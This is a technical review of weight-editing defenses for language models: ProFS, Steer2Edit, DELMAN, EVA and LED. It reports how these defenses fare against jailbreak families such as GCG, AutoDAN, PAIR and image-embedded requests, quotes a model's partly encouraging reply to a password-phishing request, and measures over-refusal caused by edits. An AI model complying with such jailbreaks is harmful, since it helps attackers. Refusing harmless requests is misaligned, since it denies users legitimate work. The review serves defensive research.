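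Even edits unrelated to safety can disturb refusals if there are enough of them. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made up to 10,000 factual edits to four models and tested them on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts. Llama3-8B's score was stable until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Because a single F1 score covered both kinds of prompt, the drop could mean more refusals of safe requests, fewer refusals of unsafe ones, or both. The edited models also produced incoherent text, so a general breakdown is at least as likely as a change in when the model refuses.

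## Can toxicity be projected out of the weights?

DINM and ToxEdit train a model to give a certain kind of answer to harmful prompts. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) instead try to remove toxicity, mainly offensive language. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), estimates which directions in the running state distinguish toxic from harmless text, then changes the later MLPs so they no longer add anything along those directions. In GPT-2 medium, this cut the toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8 without gradient training. But the edit also removes harmless content that lies along the same directions, and there is little evidence that it helps with harmful requests.

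### How ProFS finds the directions

ProFS starts from matched pairs of sentences. Uppaal and colleagues reused the Wikipedia-based pairs that Lee and colleagues had made for DPO. The method has four steps, which it repeats for each layer it edits:

1. Run the model on both sentences of each pair, record one vector for each sentence, and subtract the harmless vector from the toxic one. The differences form the rows of a matrix.
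2. Average the harmless vectors to get a mean vector $\mu$, and remove each row's component along $\mu$. This gives the matrix $T$.
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to $T$. SVD finds the direction that accounts for as much of the rows' total squared length as possible, then the best direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. Keep the first $k$ of these singular vectors, $v_1$ to $v_k$.
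4. Replace the second MLP matrix $W$ with a filtered version:

$$W' = (I - P)\,W, \qquad P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^T$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $P$ picks out the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions. Uppaal and colleagues kept two directions in GPT-2 medium and ten in each larger model. They got their best GPT-2 result by editing the last ten layers, 15 to 24.

Unlike ROME, whose edit acts through one subject's key, ProFS applies the same filter to everything the matrix produces, so it needs neither a subject nor an example jailbreak. The drawback is that the filter also acts on prompts unrelated to toxicity.

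Uppaal and colleagues interpreted the directions by looking up which words each one promotes. In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the first singular vector promotes curse words and sexual insults. The second promotes milder words such as "damn" and "stupid", along with "really" and "kinda". The third promotes words such as "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth promotes "nation", "globalization" and "empire". The mean vector $\mu$ corresponds to commas and common words such as "the" and "and".

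The second vector seems to represent informal writing as much as toxicity, which is unsurprising because the harmless sentences come from Wikipedia. Uppaal and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the "toxic" sentences aren't toxic. One is about netball associations canceling a tournament. The researchers list the promoted words only for GPT-2, so it isn't clear what the ten directions in the larger models represent. If the third and later directions represent topics in those models too, ProFS also removes several topics.

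### What the projection removes

To see what the filter does in two dimensions, suppose the toxic direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and the MLP outputs $(1, 0)$ for some token. The output's component along $v$ is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. ProFS subtracts $0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)$, which leaves $(0.64, -0.48)$. The result has no component along $v$, because $0.64 \times 0.6 - 0.48 \times 0.8 = 0$. If the first coordinate encodes something harmless, such as the topic of the sentence, the filter also removes 36% of it.

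The filter also removes outputs that point away from toxicity. An output of $(-0.6, -0.8)$ would have made the text less toxic, but ProFS reduces it to zero. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO lowers toxicity partly by strengthening such outputs, which ProFS can't do. ProFS can only help where the MLP's output usually points toward toxicity.

This may be one reason the choice of layers matters so much. When Uppaal and colleagues edited layers 1 to 10 of GPT-2 medium, the toxicity score rose from 48.0 to 74.6. Editing layers 5 to 15 instead lowered it to 44.8, and editing layers 10 to 20 lowered it to 32.0. General damage to the model may be another reason, since editing layers 1 to 10 also raised perplexity from 29.7 to 38.4. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), which removes one toxic subspace for the whole model instead of a separate one in each layer, reports similar damage. In Mistral-7B,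 perplexity was 231.7 when the projection started at layer 2, compared with 9.7 when it started at layer 3.

Removing the mean in step 2 protects the model's use of common words. It makes the toxic directions perpendicular to $\mu$, so the filter leaves the output's component along $\mu$ unchanged. Without this step, GPT-2 medium's toxicity score fell to 9.9, but its perplexity rose to 94.9 and it wrote nonsense, continuing "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and part of a Latin name.

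*GloSS over Toxicity* also tests the removal of random subspaces, a control missing from Uppaal and colleagues' main comparisons. This had little effect on toxicity and sometimes increased it, so the choice of directions matters, at least for that closely related method.

### Results against DPO

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with DPO, using 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO. They prompted the models with RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Detoxify. For the larger models, they also measured capability as average accuracy on seven benchmarks of reading comprehension, science questions and common sense. Each cell gives the scores for the original model, DPO and ProFS.

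| | Toxicity | Perplexity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.00 / 36.36 / 26.83 | 29.70 / 29.86 / 32.50 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 42.45 / 36.42 / 30.40 | 7.49 / 7.52 / 7.99 | 64.23 / 65.32 / 63.59 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 33.45 / 23.96 / 26.03 | 8.22 / 8.38 / 8.83 | 63.59 / 63.66 / 63.23 |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.47 / 45.31 / 43.49 | 14.67 / 14.37 / 13.83 | 51.57 / 51.55 / 51.80 |
| GPT-J-6B | 45.31 / 43.67 / 37.36 | 13.24 / 13.96 / 14.53 | 51.92 / 52.46 / 52.48 |

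ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO in every model except Mistral-7B-SFT, a version of Mistral already fine-tuned on instructions. The effect on OPT was only three points. Average capability changed by less than a point in each model, but perplexity rose by 7% to 10% in every model except OPT. DPO usually raised perplexity less.

However, DPO seems to have been undertrained here. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, which used the same prompts and detector, DPO cut toxicity by 61% in GPT-2 medium and 62% in Mistral-7B. In Uppaal and colleagues' experiments, DPO cut it by only 24% and 14%, and ProFS by 44% and 28%. The original models' scores differ between the two papers, so the set-ups weren't identical. Still, these figures suggest that ProFS beats a lightly trained DPO model but not a well-trained one.

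The case for ProFS is stronger when data is scarce. With 50 pairs, it lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity score to 30.6, with a perplexity of 31.4, while DPO barely changed the score (47.4). With only five pairs, ProFS still lowered the score to 40.7. Uppaal and colleagues say that DPO needs orders of magnitude more data for similar results, but DPO's score seems to plateau, at 37.6 with both 500 and 1,000 pairs and 36.4 with 2,000, so their experiments don't show that more data would be enough. ProFS is also faster, taking 16 seconds with 500 pairs on one graphics card, compared with 187 for DPO.

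Other methods can reduce toxicity further but produce worse text. DExperts, which uses an expert and an anti-expert model to adjust the predictions without changing the weights, lowered toxicity to 13.9 on GPT-2 medium. However, the text's perplexity, measured by GPT-2 XL, rose from 18.5 to 26.4, whereas with ProFS it rose only to 19.0.

### Why swapped labels make so little difference

People disagree about what counts as toxic, so preference data usually contains errors. Uppaal and colleagues simulated such errors by swapping the toxic and harmless labels in some of the 500 pairs. With half the pairs swapped, DPO raised GPT-2 medium's toxicity score to 51.4, above the unedited model's 48.0. ProFS still lowered the score to 28.2, close to the 26.8 it reached with correct labels.

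The mathematics explains this. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the subtraction, so the row $t$ of the matrix becomes $-t$. The singular vectors of $T$ depend only on

$$T^T T = \sum_i t_i t_i^T$$

where each $t_i$ is a row written as a column vector. The two minus signs cancel, so $t$ and $-t$ contribute the same amount. For example, $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, -4)$ both contribute a matrix with 9 and 16 on its diagonal and 12 elsewhere. Swapped labels can only affect the edit through $\mu$, which now averages in some toxic sentences. This effect is small because the toxic and harmless means in GPT-2 medium point in nearly the same direction.

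ProFS therefore uses the labels only to estimate the mean, so swapping every label would give almost the same edit. If half the labels are swapped at random, the data no longer shows which kind of sentence to prefer, and DPO can't learn anything useful from it. ProFS can still use the data because it needs only the sentence pairs, which stay the same.

The label-swapping test doesn't cover other errors that could do more harm. If many pairs differed in topic or style but not in toxicity, the rows themselves would change, and the leading singular vectors might represent something other than toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues warn that methods like theirs are very sensitive to the choice of singular vectors, and that a poor choice can badly damage the model.

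### Is ProFS a denoised DPO step?

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS resembles a single step of DPO with the noise removed. To show this, they replace the transformer with a much simpler model, in which the probability of a next token $y$ is proportional to $\exp(w_y^T W x)$. Here $x$ is the state that represents the preceding text, $W$ is a weight matrix and $w_y$ is the output embedding of the token. The first DPO step from the original model then changes $W$ in proportion to

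$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w_{y_i^-}(x_i^-)^T - w_{y_i^+}(x_i^+)^T\Big)$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $+$ marks the toxic text and $-$ the harmless text. The published formula has the opposite sign, which would make the model more toxic, but the argument doesn't depend on the sign.

They also assume that each state is a sum of separate parts:

$$x_i^+ = a_i^+\mu + Bf_i + Ch_i + u_i^+, \qquad x_i^- = a_i^-\mu + Ch_i + u_i^-$$

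The columns of $B$ are the toxic directions, and the columns of $C$ encode context. The vectors $f_i$ and $h_i$ set how much of each is present, $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ scale the mean, and $u_i^+$ and $u_i^-$ are noise. Substituting these sums into the DPO step gives a term that contains $B$, along with terms for the mean, the context and the noise. DPO has to average over many pairs to bring out the toxic part. ProFS subtracts the context, removes the mean and uses SVD to isolate $B$, which is why Uppaal and colleagues call it denoised.

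The argument holds only if both sentences in a pair have exactly the same context, and they don't. In one pair, both sentences start with the same words about a television advertisement, but one goes on to Donald Trump Jr. and the other to Snoop Dogg. If the context canceled, none of the singular vectors should represent topics, but the third and fourth do.

The edit also doesn't match the derivation. In the DPO step, the toxic directions appear on the right, so the step changes how $W$ responds to toxic inputs, whereas ProFS multiplies $W$ on the left, which changes what $W$ can output. The two changes would be similar if the embeddings of toxic words lay close to the toxic directions. That is plausible, given the words that the first two vectors promote, but it is an extra assumption.

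Uppaal and colleagues therefore measured the overlap in GPT-2 medium. They computed the first DPO gradient for each MLP matrix and the fraction of its length that lies in the toxic subspace on the output side. The fraction was well above that for a random matrix, and it increased in later layers and with more pairs. But it stayed below 0.5, which means that less than a quarter of the gradient's squared length lay in the subspace's two directions. A full DPO run takes many steps after this first one, and Yang and colleagues found that it ends with small shifts across all the MLP neurons.

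### Does removing offensive language help with harmful requests?

Most of the evidence for ProFS concerns the wording of short continuations. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), which uses ProFS as a baseline for another global-subspace method, scores only ten tokens per prompt. Ten tokens can contain a slur but are too few for a set of criminal instructions, which would get a low toxicity score at any length if they were politely worded.

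ProFS may work mainly by making certain words less likely. Uppaal and colleagues edited GPT-2 medium one layer at a time and found that the changes in word probabilities added up to nearly the change produced by editing all the layers together. One would expect this if each edited MLP directly lowered the probability of curse words, rather than changing how later layers process the text.

ProFS was also tested on broader preferences. After Mistral-7B was edited using 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, GPT-4o mini compared its answers with the original model's. The edited model won 78.2% of the comparisons, against 74.1% for a DPO model. In a second test, on a dataset that sorts harmful requests by type, win rates ranged from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity.

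These results are hard to interpret as evidence of safety. The judge, GPT-4, scored helpfulness and level of detail as well as harmlessness, so a win doesn't necessarily mean the model refused. In one example, a user asked how to build a fake banking site to steal colleagues' passwords. The edited model first answered that this was impossible, then added "you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed". GPT-4 preferred this to the original model's answer, which explained that encryption protects the site. In a second, more encouraging example, a user asked how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi network. The original model gave a warning and then started to list steps, while the edited model only said it couldn't be done.

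If someone swapped every preferred and rejected answer in HH-Golden, ProFS would produce almost the same model, with almost the same win rate, so the edit can't have learned which answers people prefer. It removed the main differences between the two kinds of answer, and the judge happened to favor the result. Uppaal and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and they checked harmless requests only through two published examples, in which a Mistral-7B model edited on the toxicity pairs still explained where a swear word comes from and why slurs can offend people.

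### Turning a steering direction into weight edits

Refusing a harmful request usually requires adding something to the model's output, as activation steering does with its refusal direction. A bias term in a layer could store this constant addition in the weights, but it would push every prompt equally hard toward refusal. Steer2Edit (Sun et al.) instead uses the refusal direction to rescale what selected parts of the model already do.

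The refusals used to find this direction answer harmful prompts, while the compliant responses answer ordinary questions, so the direction probably mixes refusal with the recognition of harm. Each attention head or MLP neuron $i$ then gets a rank-one change to its output matrix $W_i$:

$$W_i' = W_i + \lambda_i\,\hat v_i\hat k_i^T, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^T \hat v_i}{\lVert W_i^T \hat v_i\rVert}$$

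Here $\hat v_i$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, $\hat k_i$ determines which inputs trigger the edit, and $\lambda_i$ sets its strength. Substituting $\hat k_i$ into the first equation shows how close this is to ProFS:

$$W_i' = (I + c_i\,\hat v_i\hat v_i^T)\,W_i, \qquad c_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lVert W_i^T\hat v_i\rVert}$$

The edit is a projection that removes one direction when $c_i = -1$, and it doubles the output along that direction when $c_i = 1$. In the earlier example, doubling changes the output $(1, 0)$ to $(1.36, 0.48)$, which raises its component along $(0.6, 0.8)$ from 0.6 to 1.2. An output with a component of −0.6 moves to −1.2, further from refusal. The edit can therefore widen an existing difference between harmful and harmless requests, which adding a constant vector can't do.

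To set $\lambda_i$, Sun and colleagues compute $g_i$, the cosine similarity between a component's average output and the refusal direction. A component gets an edit only if $|g_i|$ exceeds a cutoff $\tau = \rho\alpha$. In that case $\lambda_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the size

$$|\lambda_i| = \frac{|g_i| - \tau}{\rho - \tau}$$

where $\rho$ limits the overall size of the edit and $\alpha$ controls how many components it leaves alone. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, a head with a similarity of 0.1 gets no edit because it falls below the cutoff of 0.16. A head at 0.2 gets $\lambda = 1$, and a head at −0.3, which usually works against refusal, gets $\lambda = -3.5$. The cutoff is essential. When Sun and colleagues removed it and edited every component, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 refused almost none of the jailbreaks, and their accuracy on ordinary tasks collapsed.

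### How much accuracy does refusal cost?

Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on harmful requests with two jailbreaks that each add an adversarial suffix. GCG searches for the suffix using the model's gradients, while ADV-LLM trains a language model to write it. The table gives refusal rates, then accuracy on questions about common sense (CommonsenseQA), programming (CodeMMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). It also includes AUSteer, a steering method that rescales selected activations while the model runs, at a setting that balances safety and accuracy.

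| | GCG refused | ADV-LLM refused | Common sense | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, unedited | 70.0 | 29.8 | 54.2 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, AUSteer | 83.9 | 70.6 | 47.5 | 23.1 | 20.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Steer2Edit | 95.1 | 81.2 | 45.0 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Steer2Edit | 75.2 | 71.1 | 57.0 | 50.4 | 13.1 |

In LLaMA-2, the largest gain was against ADV-LLM, the stronger attack, where the refusal rate rose from 29.8% to 81.2%. Accuracy fell on all three tasks, and the model lost more than a fifth of its correct answers in mathematics and more than a quarter in programming. AUSteer kept slightly more accuracy but refused fewer jailbreaks. Its safest setting nearly matched Steer2Edit's average refusal rate (87.5% compared with 88.2%) but cut average accuracy much further (to 16.0% compared with 28.0%).

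This advantage seems to come partly from how the edit depends on the input. Sun and colleagues replaced $\hat k_i$ with the component's average input, so that the edit responded to most prompts in much the same way. LLaMA-2's average refusal rate stayed at 88%, but its average accuracy fell from 28.0% to 21.8%.

Results on Mistral are less convincing. Sun and colleagues don't tabulate scores for the unedited model, so the size of the gain is unclear. The fully edited model scored 13.1% on mathematics, while two variants scored above 30%, which suggests that the full edit more than halved the original model's score. They chose settings by how much these improved safety, so a gentler edit might preserve more. They also report that CAA, a simple steering method that adds one direction at one layer, achieved a comparable trade-off.

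The loss of accuracy varies widely between models. In LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, Steer2Edit raised the average refusal rate from 66.6% to 97.0%, but average accuracy dropped from 51.8% to 35.7%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that also takes images, the refusal rate rose from 73.9% to 98.2%, while accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers generated new adversarial suffixes against each edited model. If they reused suffixes found for the original models, some of the improvement may disappear once an attacker adapts to the edit.

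Nearly all of the safety edits were to a small number of attention heads, mostly in later layers. Editing only MLP neurons gave smaller gains in refusal and damaged accuracy sooner. ProFS edits only MLPs and still reduces offensive language. This fits the idea that refusal and offensive language depend on partly different components, although the safety neurons Chen and colleagues found were all in the MLPs.

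## Can a direct weight edit tie harmful requests to refusal?

ROME links a subject to a new answer, such as the Space Needle to Paris. A defense can use the same kind of edit to link a subject to a refusal. *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) does this with words such as "bomb", and *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models that also take images. In Vicuna-7B, the edit cut the average success rate of three families of jailbreak from 82% to 7%. But it probably doesn't work mainly by linking harmful words to refusal, because in Llama2-7B, editing other words from the same requests blocked one family of attacks almost as well.

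### Refusal as the answer to a factual question

Factual questions are a simple test of whether an edit can produce refusal, because their subjects are clear. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used several fact editors to make models reply "I don't know" to 40 factual questions, then checked whether the models still answered other questions from the same dataset. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by the share of the correct answer's words it contained.

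In Llama2-7B-Chat, ROME lowered the score on the 40 questions to 0.01, but the score on the others was only 0.04. MEMIT did no better (0.02 and 0.01). These scores don't distinguish a model that refuses everything from one that writes nonsense, but either way the edits affected far more than their targets. AlphaEdit, which restricts the directions an edit can use, scored 0.08 on the 40 questions and 0.69 on the others.

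Li, Wang and colleagues joined several questions into one long query with a single refusal as its target, and report that ROME and MEMIT then worked much better. Questions can be combined this way because the same refusal can answer all of them, whereas each factual edit needs its own answer. DELMAN and EVA also use one refusal as the target for every edit.

### Harmful words as subjects

DELMAN and EVA start from 200 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, with no jailbreak added, and one reply: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." For language models, the two methods are essentially the same:

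1. GPT-4 (GPT-4o in EVA) picks out the word or phrase that makes each request harmful.
2. It writes several sentences containing that word, five in DELMAN. As in ROME, the key is the average of the target model's neuron activations at the word across these texts.
3. Gradient descent finds a value that makes the refusal likely, again as in ROME.
4. A formula taken from MEMIT writes all the key-value pairs into the weights together.

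Step 3 also has to protect harmless uses of the word. For each word, it minimizes

$$-\log P_v(Y \mid q) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_v(\cdot \mid u)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid u)\big)$$

where $q$ is the harmful request, $Y$ is the refusal, and $u$ is a harmless prompt. $P$ gives the original model's predictions and $P_v$ its predictions with the value $v$ in place. DELMAN sets $\lambda$ to 0.0625 and always uses a prompt of the form "What is bomb?" for $u$.

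The same value must therefore lead to a refusal in one prompt and an ordinary answer in the other. This is possible because the edit is in layers 7 and 8 of 32, so later layers can combine the new value with the rest of the prompt. Ideally, the value leads to a refusal only when the rest of the request is also suspicious. But DELMAN trains this distinction on just one pattern of harmless question.

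The formula in step 4 is

$$W' = W + RK^T(C + KK^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V - WK$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of the harmful words, and the columns of $V$ are their new values. $C$ again represents the keys of ordinary Wikipedia text. ROME maps its key exactly to the new value, whereas this formula balances the new pairs against the old ones, so the value retrieved for a key may move only part of the way to the new one.

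EVA's formula changes the whole second MLP matrix in each chosen layer, although Wang, Qiu and colleagues say that EVA "surgically edits specific neurons". For language models, they took the choice of layers from earlier work on facts. EVA locates the harmful word in the request, not a place in the model where harmful behavior is stored.

### How layer-specific editing differs

Most of the work in layer-specific editing (LED) is locating layers. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) removed runs of consecutive layers from a model and recorded which removals made it answer harmful requests it had refused. Llama2-7B, for example, gave instructions for selling organs after they removed layers 3 to 5. They call the layers that appear most often in these removals safety layers, and found them mostly early in the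 network.

LED locates "toxic layers" separately from the safety layers, by feeding the state after each layer directly into the model's output step to see which word that state makes most likely during a successful jailbreak. It uses 500 adversarial prompts for this step and selects layers 29 to 31 in both Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. DINM edits its toxic layer, but LED leaves its toxic layers unchanged and fine-tunes the safety layers and a few middle layers. This training uses 200 harmful prompts with safe responses, so that the states reaching layers 29 to 31 produce a refusal there. LED is therefore targeted fine-tuning and does not use keys or a formula to compute the update.

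Zhao and colleagues tested five attack families. The attacks' average success rate fell from 97.0% to 11.3% in Mistral-7B and from 20.8% to 0.4% in Llama2-7B. On MT-Bench, which rates answers to multi-turn questions out of 10, Mistral's score dropped from 7.26 to 7.08 and Llama2's from 6.55 to 6.48.

The choice of layer matters, but the pruning test only partly explains why. Editing a single layer of Mistral reduced the success rate of prompt-rewriting attacks from 85.0% to 12.3% for layer 4, 19.0% for layer 13, and 78.4% for layer 26. Layer 13 wasn't among the selected safety layers, yet editing it worked nearly as well as editing layer 4. Hase and colleagues similarly found that edits to facts can succeed in layers that tracing does not identify.

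### Results on the same models and attacks

Wang, Weng and colleagues compared DELMAN with LED, LoRA and SafeDecoding on the same prompts with the same judge, HarmBench's classifier. LoRA here means fine-tuning on safe answers to the 200 requests, and SafeDecoding adjusts word probabilities during generation. The attacks were GCG and AutoDAN, which optimize adversarial text, and PAIR, which rewrites requests with another language model. Each cell gives the average attack success rate over four datasets of harmful requests, then the MT-Bench score.

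| | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Llama2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.1% / 6.77 | 23.2% / 6.89 |
| LoRA | 23.2% / 5.64 | 8.6% / 6.90 |
| SafeDecoding | 10.7% / 6.61 | 1.2% / 6.17 |
| LED | 8.8% / 3.70 | 2.6% / 5.80 |
| DELMAN | 6.7% / 6.84 | 0.1% / 6.31 |

DELMAN is only slightly safer than LED. About two-thirds of its lead in Vicuna comes from GCG attacks on one dataset, JailbreakBench, where 34% succeeded against LED and 17% against DELMAN. On the HarmBench requests used for the edit, LED did better than DELMAN against GCG and PAIR in Vicuna.

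The difference in MT-Bench scores looks more important, but it may be partly due to how the DELMAN researchers re-created LED. They say no official code was available, although Zhao and colleagues give a link to theirs. The re-created LED lowered Llama2's MT-Bench score by 16%, compared with 1% in the original paper. The two versions edited the same layers but used different training data and possibly different settings, so DELMAN's advantage over a well-tuned LED is uncertain.

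Wang, Qiu and colleagues give DELMAN's figures for these two models as EVA's, and add results for three more models. The average attack success rate fell from 86.3% to 8.9% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, from 31.4% to 0.3% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 63.4% to 1.2% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It stayed low when they generated new attacks against the edited models. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.58, 0.35 and 0.34 points, respectively. Editing Vicuna took 0.4 hours on one graphics card, compared with 6.2 hours for their version of LED.

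A developer could also add edits over time. In two trials, Llama2 was given four DELMAN edits in a row, each for a different category of harm. After the four edits, GCG attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time on any dataset, and MT-Bench scores were slightly higher than after a single edit that covered all the words. These results are more encouraging than DINM's with repeated edits, but they cover only four edits to one model.

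### Words, meaning or the form of the attack?

The edit clearly doesn't depend on the form of the attack. Its training requests contain no jailbreak, yet it blocks three different families.

It is harder to tell whether the edit responds to a request's meaning or only to its words. GCG and AutoDAN leave the harmful request in the prompt, so its dangerous words can still trigger the edit. PAIR is a better test because its rewriting can replace those words. After the edit, PAIR and GCG each succeeded 7.75% of the time in Vicuna. In Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR accounted for nearly all the successful attacks, but only about 3% of its attempts succeeded. The edit therefore still works after a good deal of rewriting. However, neither paper reports how many rewritten requests still contained a word the researchers edited.

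The strongest evidence comes from tests that changed which words supply the keys. Wang, Weng and colleagues took the keys from the third-to-last word of each request, whatever it was. Wang, Qiu and colleagues took them from harmful words chosen by weaker models. All of these tests used Llama2-7B-Chat and GCG.

| Source of the edited words | Overlap with GPT-4o's words | Attack success | MT-Bench |
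|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 43.0% | 6.89 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.25% | 6.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 92.3% | 0.50% | 6.12 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 54.5% | 1.75% | 5.39 |
| Third-to-last word | – | 1.50% | 5.09 |

Choosing the wrong words weakened protection only slightly but did much more damage to ordinary answers. If the edit worked by linking particular harmful words to refusal, this choice should have let most attacks through. The result suggests that the edit makes the model more inclined to refuse in general, and that careful word choice mainly keeps this from affecting ordinary prompts. The test isn't a perfect control, because some third-to-last words may themselves be harmful. Wang, Weng and colleagues make the point about word choice themselves, noting that common words also appear in many harmless requests.

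The update formula shows how such a general tendency could arise. Because every word has the same refusal as its target, suppose that every column of $R$ is the same correction $r$. The output for any other key $q$ is then

$$W'q = Wq + r\,\big(s^T(C + KK^T)^{-1}q\big)$$

where $s$ is the sum of all the edited keys. The 200 edits then act as one rank-one edit, triggered mostly by what the keys have in common.

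For example, let the first coordinate of a key represent what harmful words share, and let each other coordinate identify a particular word. Two edited words have the keys $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, and $C$ is the identity. The number in brackets is then 0.75 for each edited word. It is 0.5 for a new harmful word with the key $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, so that word is pushed toward refusal two-thirds as strongly without being edited. For a harmless word with the key $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, it is zero. If the edited words were common, the shared coordinate would instead represent something found throughout ordinary text.

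In practice, the researchers optimize each value separately, so the corrections differ somewhat. But making the targets more varied weakens the edit. When Wang, Qiu and colleagues wrote a specific refusal for each request, the GCG attack succeeded 21.25% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.75% when they used one refusal for all requests and 54.5% without an edit. They think a single target gives a more consistent training signal and is easier to achieve with small changes to the weights.

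DELMAN also plotted the keys of harmful words from different categories and found that they overlapped heavily, which it takes as evidence that the model represents "underlying malicious intent". This could explain why edits for one category of harm often protected against others. But the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, and dangerous nouns and verbs may have similar keys because they share a topic. A better control would compare "hack" with "repair" or "bomb" with "lamp", since the third-to-last words DELMAN used for comparison may differ from harmful words in grammar as well as meaning.

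Two simple tests could show whether an edit ties refusal to words or to meaning. One would use harmful requests that avoid every edited word, and the other harmless requests that contain one, such as a question about the history of bomb disposal. An edit tied to words would miss the harmful requests and cause the model to refuse the harmless ones, while an edit tied to meaning would handle both correctly. Translating the requests would be a useful third test, because it keeps the meaning but changes the tokens the keys came from. None of the DELMAN, EVA or LED papers reports results for a translated request, or a refusal rate for harmless uses of dangerous words.

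### Harmful content inside an image

Images provide a partial test of whether the edit depends on words. Wang, Qiu and colleagues edited three models that take both text and images, first using keys from text alone. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average success rate of attacks that put the request's text inside an image fell from 46% to 10%, so the edit carried over to words the model read from a picture. On another benchmark, which combines harmful pictures with typed words, the success rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

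The full method therefore adds a key from the image. A model converts an image into tokens, and EVA selects the token that receives the most attention from the harmful word in the text. The researchers made 200 training images by combining generated pictures of harmful subjects with typed harmful words. With the image keys, the success rate on the second benchmark fell to 13%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate on the same benchmark was 51% before editing, 22% with text keys and 0% with both text and image keys.

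How well these edits work depends partly on how the image conveys the harm. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wang, Qiu and colleagues made one edit using images that contained only typed words. It stopped all typed-word attacks but reduced the success rate of picture-only attacks only from 11% to 10%. An edit made with pictures alone stopped all picture-only attacks and cut the success rate of typed-word attacks from 40% to 18%. If the model had one key for harmful meaning in both formats, the edits should have transferred better.

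As with text, an edit that uses a badly chosen image token as its key can block every attack but severely damage the model's general abilities. With a random token, no attacks succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its score on MM-Vet-v2, a benchmark of general skills with images, fell from 56.9 to 10.4. In InternVL3.5-8B, editing one well-chosen token per example left the score at 69.3, compared with 69.1 for the unedited model. Editing two tokens reduced it to 45.4, and editing three reduced it to 19.7. The researchers attribute this to over-refusal.

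### How often do the edited models refuse harmless requests?

General benchmarks measure harmless refusals only indirectly. A model that refuses everything would score badly on MT-Bench, but a fall of half a point could reflect a few refusals or slightly worse answers throughout. When Zhao and colleagues edited only early layers of Mistral, its MT-Bench score fell to 6.64, which they attribute to the model becoming too sensitive to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Replacing some of the early layers in the edit with middle layers raised the score to 7.08, but they don't report a refusal rate for such questions.

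The other benchmarks in the DELMAN and EVA papers add little reassurance. Both papers report about 98% accuracy for the unedited Llama2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wang, Qiu and colleagues report almost the same figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they describe as stronger models, so the test as they ran it barely distinguishes the models. A stable score after editing is therefore weak evidence that reasoning is intact.

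An edit without harmful words as keys has better data on ordinary requests. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, use 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to find a refusal direction $\hat s$, then add it to every matrix that writes to the running state:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat s\,\bar w^T$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. For an input $x$, the edit adds $\alpha(\bar w^T x)\hat s$ to the output, where $\bar w^T x$ is the average of the entries of the original output $Wx$. Nothing in this formula makes the added term larger for harmful prompts, and when the average is negative, the edit pushes away from refusal. Any selectivity must come from how the rest of the model responds.

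Even so, the edit had little effect on how most of the nine chat models tested handled ordinary requests. Compliance with 512 ordinary instructions fell by less than two percentage points, if at all, in the seven models with 2 billion parameters or more, by 3.3 points in Llama-3.2-1B and by 7.2 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In Yi-6B-Chat, refusals of plainly harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while compliance with the ordinary instructions fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than a point in every model.

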